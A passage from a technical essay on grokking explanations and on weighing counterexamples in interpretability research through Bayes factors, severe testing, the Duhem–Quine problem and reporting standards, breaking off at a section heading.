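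### Weight norm, competing circuits and lazy training

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the weight norm, which measures the overall size of a network's weights. They trained networks while holding the norm at different values. The training loss was close to zero at every norm above a certain size, but the test loss was low only around one value, w_c. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly, but then has to wait for weight decay to shrink the norm. If the norm starts at w₀ and the weight decay is γ, then

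w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−γt), so the delay is about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay should double the delay before the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between the training and test loss curves "the cause of grokking", and they used it to control grokking. They produced grokking in a network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits by enlarging its initial weights. They also held the weight norm of a transformer that adds modulo 113 at 0.8 times its usual starting value, which almost eliminated grokking.

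Varma and colleagues built a simulation to show that their three ingredients are sufficient for grokking. The memorising and generalising circuits are fixed lookup tables, and training adjusts only their strength. The test loss fell late when the generalising table was slower to learn and more efficient, meaning that it needed smaller weights. The test loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient, and it fell at once when both tables learned at the same speed.

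This account also led to a new prediction, that memorising should be more efficient than generalising below some critical amount of data. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the weights needed for a general rule don't grow with the number of examples it covers. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already generalised and trained them further on a small part of the data. Below a sharp threshold in the amount of data, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, which they call "ungrokking". The strength of the weight decay did not change the threshold.

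The account of Kumar and colleagues, in which the network learns better features late, rests on a distinction between lazy and rich training. In lazy training, the weights w stay so close to their initial values w₀ that the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the network behaves like a linear model that uses its initial features, while in rich training the features change. Generalization is delayed longer when the initial features suit the task badly. Kumar and colleagues control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. Lowering α without changing the initial weights removed grokking both on handwritten digits and in a transformer that adds modulo 113.

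### Grokking while the weights grow

For their main counterexample to the weight-based accounts, Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to add modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose, and they saw the same pattern with most other moduli they tried. The experiment was small, since there are only 529 sums modulo 23 and training on 90% of them left about 53 for testing.

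This refutes the claim that a network must shrink its weights to grok. Liu and colleagues had already met a milder version of the problem when their network for predicting a property of molecules grokked with zero weight decay. They inferred that training must contain some implicit regularisation, a built-in preference for certain solutions. They may be right about that network, but implicit regularisation that works by shrinking the weight norm can't explain grokking in Kumar and colleagues' network, because its norm grew.

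Varma and colleagues' account is less vulnerable. They had already conceded that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete, but not incorrect. They suggest that some other effect also favours the generalising circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay falls but does not always disappear. Until someone measures the other effect separately, though, the suggestion only reconciles the theory with the counterexample and is not evidence for it. Appeals to unstable training had a similar weakness before anyone could measure stability.

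The modulo 23 network doesn't affect the evidence from ungrokking, which comes from networks trained with weight decay. Someone who rejects the circuit account because of that network would still have to explain ungrokking, and it isn't obvious why a network that has already left lazy training should go back to memorising when it gets less data.

### Rounding errors that made weight decay look necessary

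Even if weight decay is unnecessary for grokking, many networks failed to grok without it. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors were stopping them.

Most of these networks use softmax, which raises e to the power of each answer's score and divides each result by the total. A 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so once the right answer's score leads a rival's by about 17, the rival's term is too small to change the total. When this happens for every rival, the computed loss is exactly zero and training stops adjusting the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues saw networks trained without weight decay begin to generalise, then stop when these rounding errors set in. With 64-bit numbers, the errors came later and the networks generalised further.

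They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113, which had previously only memorised, now grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. This is a better counterexample than the modulo 23 network because it keeps a standard grokking task and changes only the step suspected of causing the earlier failures. Those failures were evidence that grokking needs weight decay only under the auxiliary assumption that the computer's arithmetic was accurate enough.

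Prieto and colleagues also offer their own explanation of the delay. After a network has fitted its training data, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all the scores, which changes none of the answers. When they removed the part of each training step that does this scaling, a transformer reached perfect test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, with no delay.

Scaling probably delays generalisation in these networks, but it can't be necessary for grokking in general. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking in a network trained on squared error, which rises when scores overshoot their targets, so the network couldn't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) also describes models whose grokking doesn't depend on weight decay or numerical precision.

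### Grokking in linear models and Gaussian processes

The lazy-to-rich account also has a counterexample. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs. The model learns to copy a "teacher", a second linear model with fixed weights, and an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a chosen cut-off. The basic version has no weight decay.

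Let r be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and let η be the learning rate. When r is below 1, late in training,

unseen loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √r)²

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

With nine inputs for every ten examples, the loss on unseen examples is about 380 times the training loss. Both losses shrink at the same rate, so the unseen loss crosses the cut-off much later. At a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 56,000 steps, compared with about 40 steps when there is one input for every ten examples.

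A linear model has no features to learn, so it can't pass from lazy to rich training. When r is below 1, it also has only one solution to approach, so no memorising circuit can compete with a generalising one. If the model's behaviour counts as grokking, grokking requires neither feature learning nor competition between circuits.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in Gaussian processes, statistical models that make predictions from the similarity between a new example and the training examples. They also produced it in linear regression with a contrived setup: two training points, three added irrelevant inputs, and starting weights of 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. Such a case provides little evidence about how common grokking is, but one case is enough to show that it can occur outside neural networks.

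When Miller and colleagues removed regularisation, the penalty on complexity, their linear model and Gaussian processes stopped grokking. Levi and colleagues' linear model groks without it. So whether grokking requires regularisation can vary even among linear models.

### Weight decay without grokking

A case where the cause is present but the effect is absent counts instead against the claim that the cause is sufficient. Two studies from 2026 varied weight decay on modular addition. The table gives the percentage of runs that grokked.

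| Weight decay | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 97 | – | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Modulo 10 | 20 | – | 27 | 90 | – | 0 | – | – |

The first row comes from *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). The second comes from *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which used a network with only about 12,000 weights. With a weight decay of 1, every run grokked in one study and none did in the other.

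These results refute the claim that weight decay is sufficient by itself, but not Varma and colleagues' claim that their three ingredients are sufficient together. One ingredient is a memorising circuit that does well on the training data. At a weight decay of 5, the modulo 97 networks apparently never fitted their training data, so they lacked this ingredient. A counterexample to the three-ingredient claim would be a network that has all three, each measured separately, and still fails to grok.

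The absence of grokking at low weight decay is equally weak evidence that weight decay is necessary. The networks might have grokked with more training, or rounding errors might have stopped them.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, worked out how much weight decay is too much in a simple model. Each example contains one useful input of strength ε and many irrelevant random ones. Training ends with the useful input contributing

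θ = 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative

where λ is the weight decay and q is roughly the share of the labels that the irrelevant inputs can't fit. A perfect model has θ = 1. With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant inputs, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 reduces θ to zero and the model never generalises. If ε is 0.1, the same weight decay leaves θ at about 0.9, and the model groks. It also groks with no weight decay at all. So the same dose can prevent grokking or allow it, depending on the strength of the signal.

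### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

If weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient, it may seem odd to call it a cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1965 that most causes are like this. Suppose that a short circuit starts a house fire. It was not sufficient, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an arsonist could have burned the house down. But those three conditions together were sufficient, and the other two would not have produced a fire without the short circuit. On Mackie's view, a cause is typically one needed part of one sufficient set:

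(A and B and C) or (D and E) or …

For networks that learn addition modulo 113, one set of conditions sufficient for grokking seems to include training on a small share of the addition table, ordinary softmax in 32-bit arithmetic and moderate weight decay. If researchers remove only the weight decay, the network memorises the training data but doesn't generalise. Weight decay is therefore a cause of grokking in that setting, even though a different softmax can replace it and Kumar and colleagues' shallow network needs neither to grok.

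Mackie's idea makes it easy to keep a favourite cause, since almost anything could belong to some set of conditions sufficient for the effect. A defender has to name the other conditions in the set and show that the effect disappears when the cause is removed and those conditions stay in place.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the weight norm this way in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. When they trained networks normally on modular addition, grokking occurred at nearly the same norm whatever share of the data they used for training. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, at values from 0.85 to 1.15 times the usual one. The networks grokked at every norm tested, so no particular norm is necessary and the norm does not have to fall. But the time to grok grew exponentially with the norm. By their fitted curve, raising the norm by a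 tenth of its usual value roughly doubles that time.

The norm therefore affects *when* these networks grok. The change in norm must be sustained, because after a single rescaling the network soon returned to its usual norm and grokked at about the usual time. The effect was also different with layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations and so largely separates the size of the output from the size of the weights. As recently as 2025, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* described the norm's causal role as unclear. Truong and colleagues have clarified it for networks without normalisation.

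Their result fits Kumar and colleagues' argument that large initial weights matter because they make training lazy. In a two-layer network, doubling the initial weights has about the same effect as multiplying α by four. The weight norm and laziness may therefore describe the same cause where the norm sets the scale of the output. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the accounts similarly. It describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow phase in which weight decay moves the network towards the rich one.

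### "That isn't really grokking"

A defender of the circuit account could reply that Levi and colleagues' linear model does not grok and only produces a similar graph. This reply is fair only if the delayed rise in test accuracy is a sign of grokking that other processes can also produce, rather than the definition of grokking.

Researchers mostly define grokking by the shape of a learning curve, but they don't all use the same curve. Miller and colleagues find it unclear whether the rise in accuracy has to be sudden, and they accept gradual rises. Kumar and colleagues look at loss instead of accuracy because the choice of accuracy measure can mislead. If grokking is defined by the curve, the linear model groks, and grokking may have no single explanation.

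If the curve is only a sign of grokking, someone defending the theory needs to distinguish the counterexample from the original cases without relying on that theory. Defining grokking as "what happens when a generalising circuit displaces a memorising one" would make the circuit account true by definition.

The linear model differs from Power and colleagues' transformer in how its unseen loss changes and how its accuracy is measured. Levi and colleagues show that the linear model's unseen loss changes at a rate of −4η times its training loss. A training loss is never negative, so the unseen loss never rises. The model improves on unseen examples from the first step, and its accuracy jumps late only because the loss eventually passes the cut-off for a correct answer. Levi and colleagues call the jump an artefact of how they define accuracy. In the transformer, the unseen loss rose for tens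 of thousands of steps before it fell, and answers were marked right or wrong without a loss cut-off.

This is a good reason to set the linear model aside when explaining the transformer, but it doesn't apply to the other counterexamples. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network without weight decay, on a quadratic function, and its test loss also rose before it fell. Prieto and colleagues used the same tasks that the weight-based accounts are based on.

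### What would show a shared mechanism

Similar accuracy curves are poor evidence of a common mechanism. Gning and Dohmatob produced them in two ways within a single model. When there are clearly fewer irrelevant inputs than examples, test accuracy rises late because the model is slow to learn the useful input. When the two numbers are nearly equal, the model can learn the useful input well before test accuracy recovers, because the influence of the irrelevant inputs takes even longer to fade. Telling these cases apart requires tracking the weights as well as the accuracy.

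It is better evidence if two models respond the same way to an intervention, but this can also mislead. Larger initial weights lengthen the delay in Kumar and colleagues' networks because they make training lazier. They also lengthen it in Levi and colleagues' linear model, but only because they raise the starting loss, which then has further to fall before it reaches the cut-off.

The most useful intervention is one that should produce different results under each mechanism. If a network needs new features to generalise, then preventing its features from changing should stop it from generalising at all. Kumar and colleagues found that when α is extremely large, their network acts as a linear model with its initial features, and its final test performance is poor. Levi and colleagues' model is linear from the start and generalises perfectly when r is below 1. So the two delays have different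 causes, despite the similar accuracy curves.

An explanation can also gain support when its quantitative predictions match experiments. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived the exact delay for linear models with weight decay. When the decay is weak, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and delays in modular addition followed the same rule. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved bounds on the delay in a linear model with weight decay and found that these also describe non-linear networks.

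These matches suggest that some linear models share a mechanism with neural networks when both have weight decay. But Liu and colleagues also predict a delay inversely proportional to weight decay, so the match does not favour Kim's mechanism over theirs. The proportionality is also only approximate in practice, since raising the weight decay tenfold in the modulo 97 runs, from 0.1 to 1, cut the time to grok about sixfold. Kim's theory makes more distinctive predictions about interventions on the slowly fading part of the weights, and testing them could distinguish the two accounts.

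Power and colleagues' division network remains hard to explain because it grokked with softmax and no weight decay, a combination in which rounding errors often prevent grokking. Prieto and colleagues suspect that sudden spikes in the loss, known as slingshots, can keep such networks from stalling completely. One could test this by repeating the division run with 64-bit arithmetic and, separately, with the spikes suppressed.

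## Calculate how far one counterexample should move belief

A real counterexample refutes a strict claim, but readers are rarely certain that a reported counterexample is real. They also often care more about a generic claim, or about large models that nobody has examined in the same way. In such cases, readers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the evidence should change their beliefs.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

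Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) gives a conventional scale on which a factor of 1 to 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and 10 to 30 is strong. To grade evidence against a claim on this scale, one inverts the fraction.

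The inputs to the examples about neural networks below are invented. They show how the arithmetic works, and nobody has measured the real values.

### Is the counterexample real?

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a strict claim when a research group reports a counterexample. If the claim is true, the group must have misread its network, and the reader puts the chance of such a report at 10%. If the claim is false, the reader puts the chance of a report at 50%, because researchers can easily miss an exception. The odds that the claim is true fall from 4 to 4 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.8, so the reader's confidence drops to about 44%.

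If a second group independently reports a counterexample, the odds fall by the same factor again, to 0.16, and the belief falls to 14%. "Independently" means that once we know whether the claim is true, the first report doesn't change the probability of the second.

A second group that uses the same method on the same kind of network doesn't meet this condition. If the claim is true, whatever caused the first group's misreading will probably cause the second group to make the same mistake. For example, the repeat might agree with the original 90% of the time if the claim is true and 95% of the time if it is false.

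| Evidence | Factor | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 80% |
| One report | 0.10/0.50 | 44% |
| A second report by the same method | 0.90/0.95 | 43% |
| A second, independent report instead | 0.10/0.50 | 14% |

The philosopher William Wimsatt made the optimistic case for using several methods. If each method misleads us with probability p, independently of the others, then all n mislead us with probability pⁿ. Three independent methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in a thousand. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, objects that scientists' methods are rarely independent. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and then saw mineral dust do the same. The two experiments shared most of their possible sources of error, including the water. The dust experiment was still informative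 because it ruled out the explanation that a vital force in the pollen caused the motion.

Similarly, retraining a network from a new random start rules out a fluke of one training run but can't reveal a flaw in the probe.

Repeating a test is more valuable when errors are random. If unreliable instruments give random answers, two matching answers from the same instrument suggest that it is reliable, and some philosophers have used this to argue that repeating a test can be better than varying it. Claveau (2013) showed that varying the test is better again when unreliable sources are systematically biased, although more independence does not always give stronger support. Errors in interpreting networks are usually closer to the biased case, since the same tool applied to the same kind of network tends to mislead in the same direction.

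In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes found that repeating a study can be better than varying the evidence, even when the source may be biased. In their formula, an ordinary study confirms a true hypothesis 95% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If a biased study always confirms a true hypothesis, repetition is better as long as the biased study confirms a false one less than 21% of the time. But a study biased towards confirmation should confirm false hypotheses at least as often as an ordinary study does, so with these numbers repetition is better only when that rate is between 20% and 21%.

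### How common are exceptions?

For a generic claim, the quantity of interest is a frequency. Let p be the share of a network's features that it represents linearly. One can describe an uncertain belief about p with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which gives each value of p a weight proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, with mean a/(a + b)

A Beta(18, 2) belief about p, the share of features that are linear, has a mean of 90%. If a feature drawn at random turns out not to be linear, which has probability 1 − p, we multiply the prior density by 1 − p. This raises the second parameter from 2 to 3. The new belief is Beta(18, 3), with a mean of 18/21, or about 86%.

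A counterexample should lower a belief less when the belief rested on more evidence. Beta(1.8, 0.2) and Beta(180, 20) both have means of 90%, but one counterexample lowers the first mean to 60% and the second to just under 90%.

None of these distributions assigns any probability to the strict claim that p is exactly 100%. A reader who thinks that claim might be true has to give it its own probability, for example 30%, and spread the other 70% according to Beta(18, 2). The expected share of linear features is then 93%. One verified exception lowers the probability of the strict claim from 30% to zero, but lowers the expected share only from 93% to 86%.

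The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, traces this device to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a way for well-tested universal theories to have a probability above zero. Popper assigned a probability of zero to any such theory that covers infinitely many cases.

Refuting a strict claim also doesn't establish how often exceptions occur. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", but Mayo points out that it gives no good reason to believe that 90% of swans are white rather than 30%. Van Dongen and colleagues use the same example and agree that it takes a large sample to distinguish a frequency of 90% from one below 80%.

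### Exceptions that someone went looking for

The drop to 86% assumed a random draw, and researchers who want to challenge a claim don't draw at random. Suppose that they search 1,000 features and announce only that they found an exception. Treating the features as separate draws, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − p¹⁰⁰⁰

This probability is almost exactly 1 whether half of all features are linear or 99% are. The announcement therefore lowers the Beta(18, 2) belief from 90% by only about 0.003 percentage points. It shows that exceptions are possible, which refutes a strict claim, but it gives almost no information about how common they are. Engels and colleagues found their circles by searching 1,000 clusters of directions in this way.

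Knowing the other results can even reverse the effect of an exception. If the researchers had drawn 20 features at random and found that 19 were linear and one was not, the belief would become Beta(37, 3), and its mean would rise to 92.5%.

Lists of published examples have a similar problem. If researchers examine 1,000 features, of which 950 are linear, they might publish 2% of the linear results, which are expected, and 20% of the exceptions, which are surprising. The literature would then contain 19 linear features and 10 exceptions, so exceptions would make up about a third of the published cases but only 5% of the features examined. Exceptions also make up roughly a third of Lee and colleagues' table of studies. A list could also underrepresent exceptions, if researchers drop features that their linear tools fail to find. Nobody can calculate the true share of exceptions from the list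 without knowing both publication rates.

Examining more networks also makes a false alarm more likely. If a strict claim is true and each network has a 10% chance of being misread as a counterexample, a group that examines 20 networks has an 88% chance of finding at least one false counterexample. A reader who learns only that the group found one should lower an 80% belief to about 78%, not to 44%.

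Mayo considers this a basic weakness of Bayes factors as they are commonly used. In her example, a clinical trial finds no benefit, and the researcher then searches the data until some subgroup of patients appears to have improved. The Bayes factor for that subgroup is the same as if the researcher had named it in advance, although the search was likely to turn up some such subgroup by chance. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayes factor depends only on the data observed, but they think researchers should guard against misleading results earlier, when they design the experiment and choose specific hypotheses.

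The calculations above account for the search only because they use "a search of 1,000 features found an exception" as the evidence. A reader who hears only about the exception can't make that correction.

### Does the finding carry over to large models?

The onion representation that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks raises the question of whether large language models use onions too. Suppose a reader gave a 10% chance that they do somewhere, and thinks small networks would show one 60% of the time if large models use them and 40% of the time if they don't. The finding is then 1.5 times as likely if large models use onions, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the reader's belief rises to about 14%.

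If the small networks had shown no onion, the factor would have been 0.40/0.60, and the belief would have fallen to 7%. The reader could have calculated both numbers before anyone trained a network, and seen that either result would provide only anecdotal evidence about large models. Van Dongen and colleagues recommend this kind of forecast for choosing experiments. They average the strength of the evidence over all possible results, and find that the average is highest when the hypotheses are specific and make sharply different predictions.

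The factor is small because the small networks must hold everything in one state, whereas transformers can look back at earlier text. Training ten more small recurrent networks would hardly raise it, since they would all differ from transformers in the same way. Finding an onion in a much larger but equally crowded network would be better evidence. If that finding were five times as likely when large language models use onions as when they don't, it would raise the belief that they do from 10% to 36%.

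### Dividing the blame between a claim and an assumption

A prediction can fail because the claim is false or because an auxiliary assumption is false, which is known as the Duhem–Quine problem. A single percentage for "the report is mistaken" hides this problem. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), the philosopher Jon Dorling calculated how belief in the claim and belief in the assumption should each change.

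Dorling's example is the moon's gradual speeding-up. The mathematician Laplace seemed to have derived it from Newton's theory, but the astronomer Adams later found an error in the derivation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Most astronomers kept the theory (T) and gave up an auxiliary assumption (H), that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter.

Dorling gave T a starting probability of 0.9 and H one of 0.6, and treated them as independent. If H is false, the observation is equally likely whether or not T is true. If H is true and T is false, the observation needs a rival theory that predicts it. Let s be the share of belief in rivals that goes to theories of this kind, which Dorling put at 2%. Then

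odds on T after = odds on T before / (1 + s × odds on H before)

odds on H after = s × P(T is false) × odds on H before

Belief in Newton's theory falls from 90% to 89.7%, while belief in the auxiliary assumption falls from 60% to 0.3%. Dorling argued that the astronomers' reaction was therefore rational and not dogmatic. Even if the auxiliary assumption starts at 99%, it falls to 16.5%, while Newton's theory falls only to 75%, so a counterexample can cause the more probable of the two to lose more belief. Newton's theory lost little because almost none of its rivals could explain the observation either.

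The dispute over the Othello network has the same structure. Here T is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, with a prior of 80%, and H is the assumption that the network uses disc colour as a feature, with a prior of 90%. The table shows the updated beliefs for three values of s after linear probes fail to read the colour.

| Share of belief in rivals that predict the failure | T: all features are directions | H: colour is a feature the network uses |
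|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 3% |
| 50% | 42% | 47% |
| 100% | 29% | 64% |

Dorling's 2% would be far too low here, because any rival to the hypothesis allows some non-linear features. At 50%, both beliefs end up near even odds, so it makes sense to investigate separately whether the network uses colour, as Nanda and colleagues did. If their evidence convinces a reader that the network uses "mine or yours" and not colour, belief in T returns to 80%, because the failed probe no longer counts against it. If the evidence had shown that the network does use colour, belief in T would have dropped to zero.

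The bottom row is also what follows from learning only that T and H can't both be true. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2001 for isolating this part of the evidence, which for independent assumptions gives

P(T after) = P(T)(1 − P(H)) / (1 − P(T)P(H))

Under Strevens's formula, the assumption that was less probable to begin with always loses more probability. In the moon example, Newton's theory ends up at 78% and the auxiliary assumption at 13%. These figures differ from Dorling's only because of what the rival theories predict, so a reader who uses the formula alone has to consider the rivals separately.

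Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, dismisses such calculations as a "homework problem". One can find starting probabilities to justify any verdict, and swapping the numbers for T and H would have shifted the blame to Newton's theory. The calculation shows what follows from the astronomers' opinions, but not whether tidal friction affects the moon's apparent motion. This criticism is fair if Dorling's result is treated as a verdict, but it is less damaging to the formulas, which also identify the assumption most worth testing.

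### How severely was the claim tested?

Mayo's alternative does not use degrees of belief. A claim passes a severe test only if it fits the data and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. Researchers then test each auxiliary assumption separately, regardless of what they think of the main theory.

Mayo's main example is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers found that starlight passing near the sun bends by more than Newton's theory allowed. Defenders of Newton proposed other causes, such as air cooled by the moon's shadow acting as a lens, but this required a temperature drop that nobody had observed. The physicist Oliver Lodge wanted to save the ether, through which he hoped to communicate with his dead son. Mayo notes that under Dorling's account, Lodge's beliefs would have justified blaming an auxiliary assumption, yet scientists on both sides asked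 for independent evidence of the proposed cause.

Researchers could also use the same rule to excuse an awkward result. The astronomers set aside some photographs from Sobral in Brazil that agreed with Newton's prediction, because the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Their notes recorded a serious change of focus, so they had evidence of the fault apart from the unwelcome result.

Prieto and colleagues met this standard when they argued that rounding errors had stopped some networks from grokking without weight decay. They repeated the training with more precise arithmetic, and the networks generalised further. If rounding had not been the problem, the extra precision should have made little difference.

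The tests of the onion representation also differ in severity. The onion probe worked equally well on networks thought to use a linear code, so it was not a severe test. The onion intervention did much worse on those networks, so it is a more severe test, though not a decisive one.

Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's formal measure of severity leaves out context. In one of her examples, a water plant's cooling system discharges water that should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and an average of 153 would be an emergency. Engineers measure an average of 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16, and this would not change if the normal temperature were 100 degrees. Van Dongen and colleagues find that absurd, since water 52 degrees too hot calls for action. But a reading of 152 is poor evidence for "above 153" in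 both cases, and the need to act comes from the harm that being wrong could do. Severity was never meant to measure that harm, so anyone who has to make a decision needs to consider it separately.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

The probability that a reported counterexample is real depends heavily on how often researchers misread networks. If the misreading rate in the first example is 2% instead of 10%, one report lowers belief from 80% to 14%, but if the rate is 30%, belief falls only to 71%. The disputes over Othello, the Clock and permutations show that misreadings happen, but these cases are well known partly because someone challenged the first reading, so they are not a random sample either. Researchers could estimate the rate by building networks that run known programs, as Sun and Toneva did, and asking other groups to interpret them without being told the answer.

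The share of linear features is even harder to justify, because calculating it requires a list of a network's features, and researchers don't agree on what a feature is. A precise figure such as 86% would be meaningless for a real language model. But the contrast between a random exception and one found by searching doesn't depend on that figure, nor does the advice to ask how many features someone examined.

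Dorling required that a conclusion survive reasonable changes to the inputs, and the conclusion about onions does. Any factor between 1.1 and 3 raises a 10% belief to between 11% and 25%, so a reader who started out doubtful should still think it unlikely that large models use onions.

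## Report a counterexample and decide which methods to keep using

A reader who hears only that someone found an exception can't tell how common such exceptions are or what would make this one disappear. Authors can supply most of that information with little effort when the network is small. People who use probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors then have to decide whether to keep using them, because a method can remain useful after the claim behind it has failed.

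### What a counterexample paper should state

The table lists five things to report, using the onion representation in small recurrent networks as the example.

| What to state | In the onion case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and its form | Strict: networks represent all features as directions | A less dramatic headline |
| Where the case appears and disappears | It appears in 64-unit networks that receive their own output, and disappears in 64-unit networks that don't | Training variants of the network |
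| The number of random starts | Five for each size | More training runs |
| Controls | The onion intervention, tried on networks that seem to use a linear code | Finding or building a case with a known answer |
| The result that would have counted the other way | Linear probes recover the sequences from the 64-unit networks | Committing to it before the experiment |

The number of random starts needed depends on the form of the claim. One reproducible case refutes a strict claim, but "networks of this kind learn onions" is a generic claim, and five successes in five runs support it only weakly. If a pattern appears in all n runs, the lowest true frequency p that is compatible with this at 95% confidence is given by

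pⁿ = 0.05

For five runs, p is about 55%. It takes 59 successes in 59 runs to raise it to 95%.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat their experiments perfectly, which most scientists can't. This applies to a saved network, but retraining from a new random start produces a different one, so authors should publish the trained weights as well as the code. Researchers were able to re-examine the Clock and the Pizza because the original networks were available.

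### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the same two researchers, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, propose criteria for choosing between explanations. They begin with the dispute over permutations, where researchers had no agreed rules for choosing between the two accounts. From the philosophy of science, they collect "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. A good explanation should be falsifiable, simple, and fruitful. A fruitful explanation predicts data nobody had when it was proposed.

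The virtue that bears most directly on counterexamples is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit to it raises the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is the complexity of E.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a generic claim gives a certain kind of exception a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each such exception worsens the claim's fit by about 10 bits. If adding a clause that predicts these exceptions makes the claim 30 bits more complex, one exception does not justify the clause, but five do.

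A strict claim, by contrast, gives any exception a probability of zero, so a single exception makes its log score minus infinity. Any clause that removes the contradiction then improves the score, however contrived. Because the score can't distinguish a good repair from an excuse here, Lakatos's test of new predictions is more useful.

The formula is hard to use mainly because researchers have no agreed measure of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an open question. They favour compact proofs, which Wu and colleagues used to calculate guaranteed accuracy for permutation networks, because these proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

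McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes a cheaper demand. McCormick writes about machine learning in science generally, where many mechanisms can fit the same data. For example, foul air really did predict disease, so recording more outbreaks could not show whether smells or germs were responsible. Anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should therefore do at least one of the following:

- state the assumptions that single it out, and what they leave open;
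- run a test on which the rival mechanisms differ;
- describe the rivals that survive, and say what would rule them out.

A counterexample paper can meet the last of these in a paragraph. That paragraph would have helped in the permutation dispute, where the early evidence was consistent with both interpretations.

### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* shows the value and the limits of setting numerical thresholds in advance. In the paper, Jordan McCann trained a small transformer on sequences of brackets, gave an account of how it works, and tested the account against fixed thresholds. McCann then applied the account to four retrained networks.

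| What has to match | Threshold | Original network | Retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (average divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Weights, after allowing for equivalent descriptions (largest error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured effects of altering or removing components (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Over 0.999 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

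The account narrowly failed the output test on the original network, and McCann reported the failure instead of loosening the threshold. As a control, McCann blurred the part of the network that represents how deeply the brackets are nested. The blurred version scored 977 times worse, which showed that the test could detect a worse failure.

The successes on the original network are less impressive, as McCann acknowledges. The account was a lightly rewritten copy of that network, so the weights had to match. The formula for predicting components' effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. These parts of the account could fail only on the retrained networks, and they clearly did. That failure led McCann to the idea that the networks differ mainly by a rotation.

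The original plan specified a different prediction formula, whose correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. The replacement formula was bound to succeed. McCann had also planned to compare the network with an independently written program, but used the rewritten copy instead. McCann discloses both changes, yet describes a third, to the training penalty, as the project's "one deviation" from the plan. Besides a threshold, authors therefore have to set in advance what they will measure and what they will compare it with, and list every later change.

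Committing in advance takes almost no computing time, but it requires a pilot run. McCann changed the training penalty because the planned one made the output threshold impossible to reach.

### Standards for claims, not for methods

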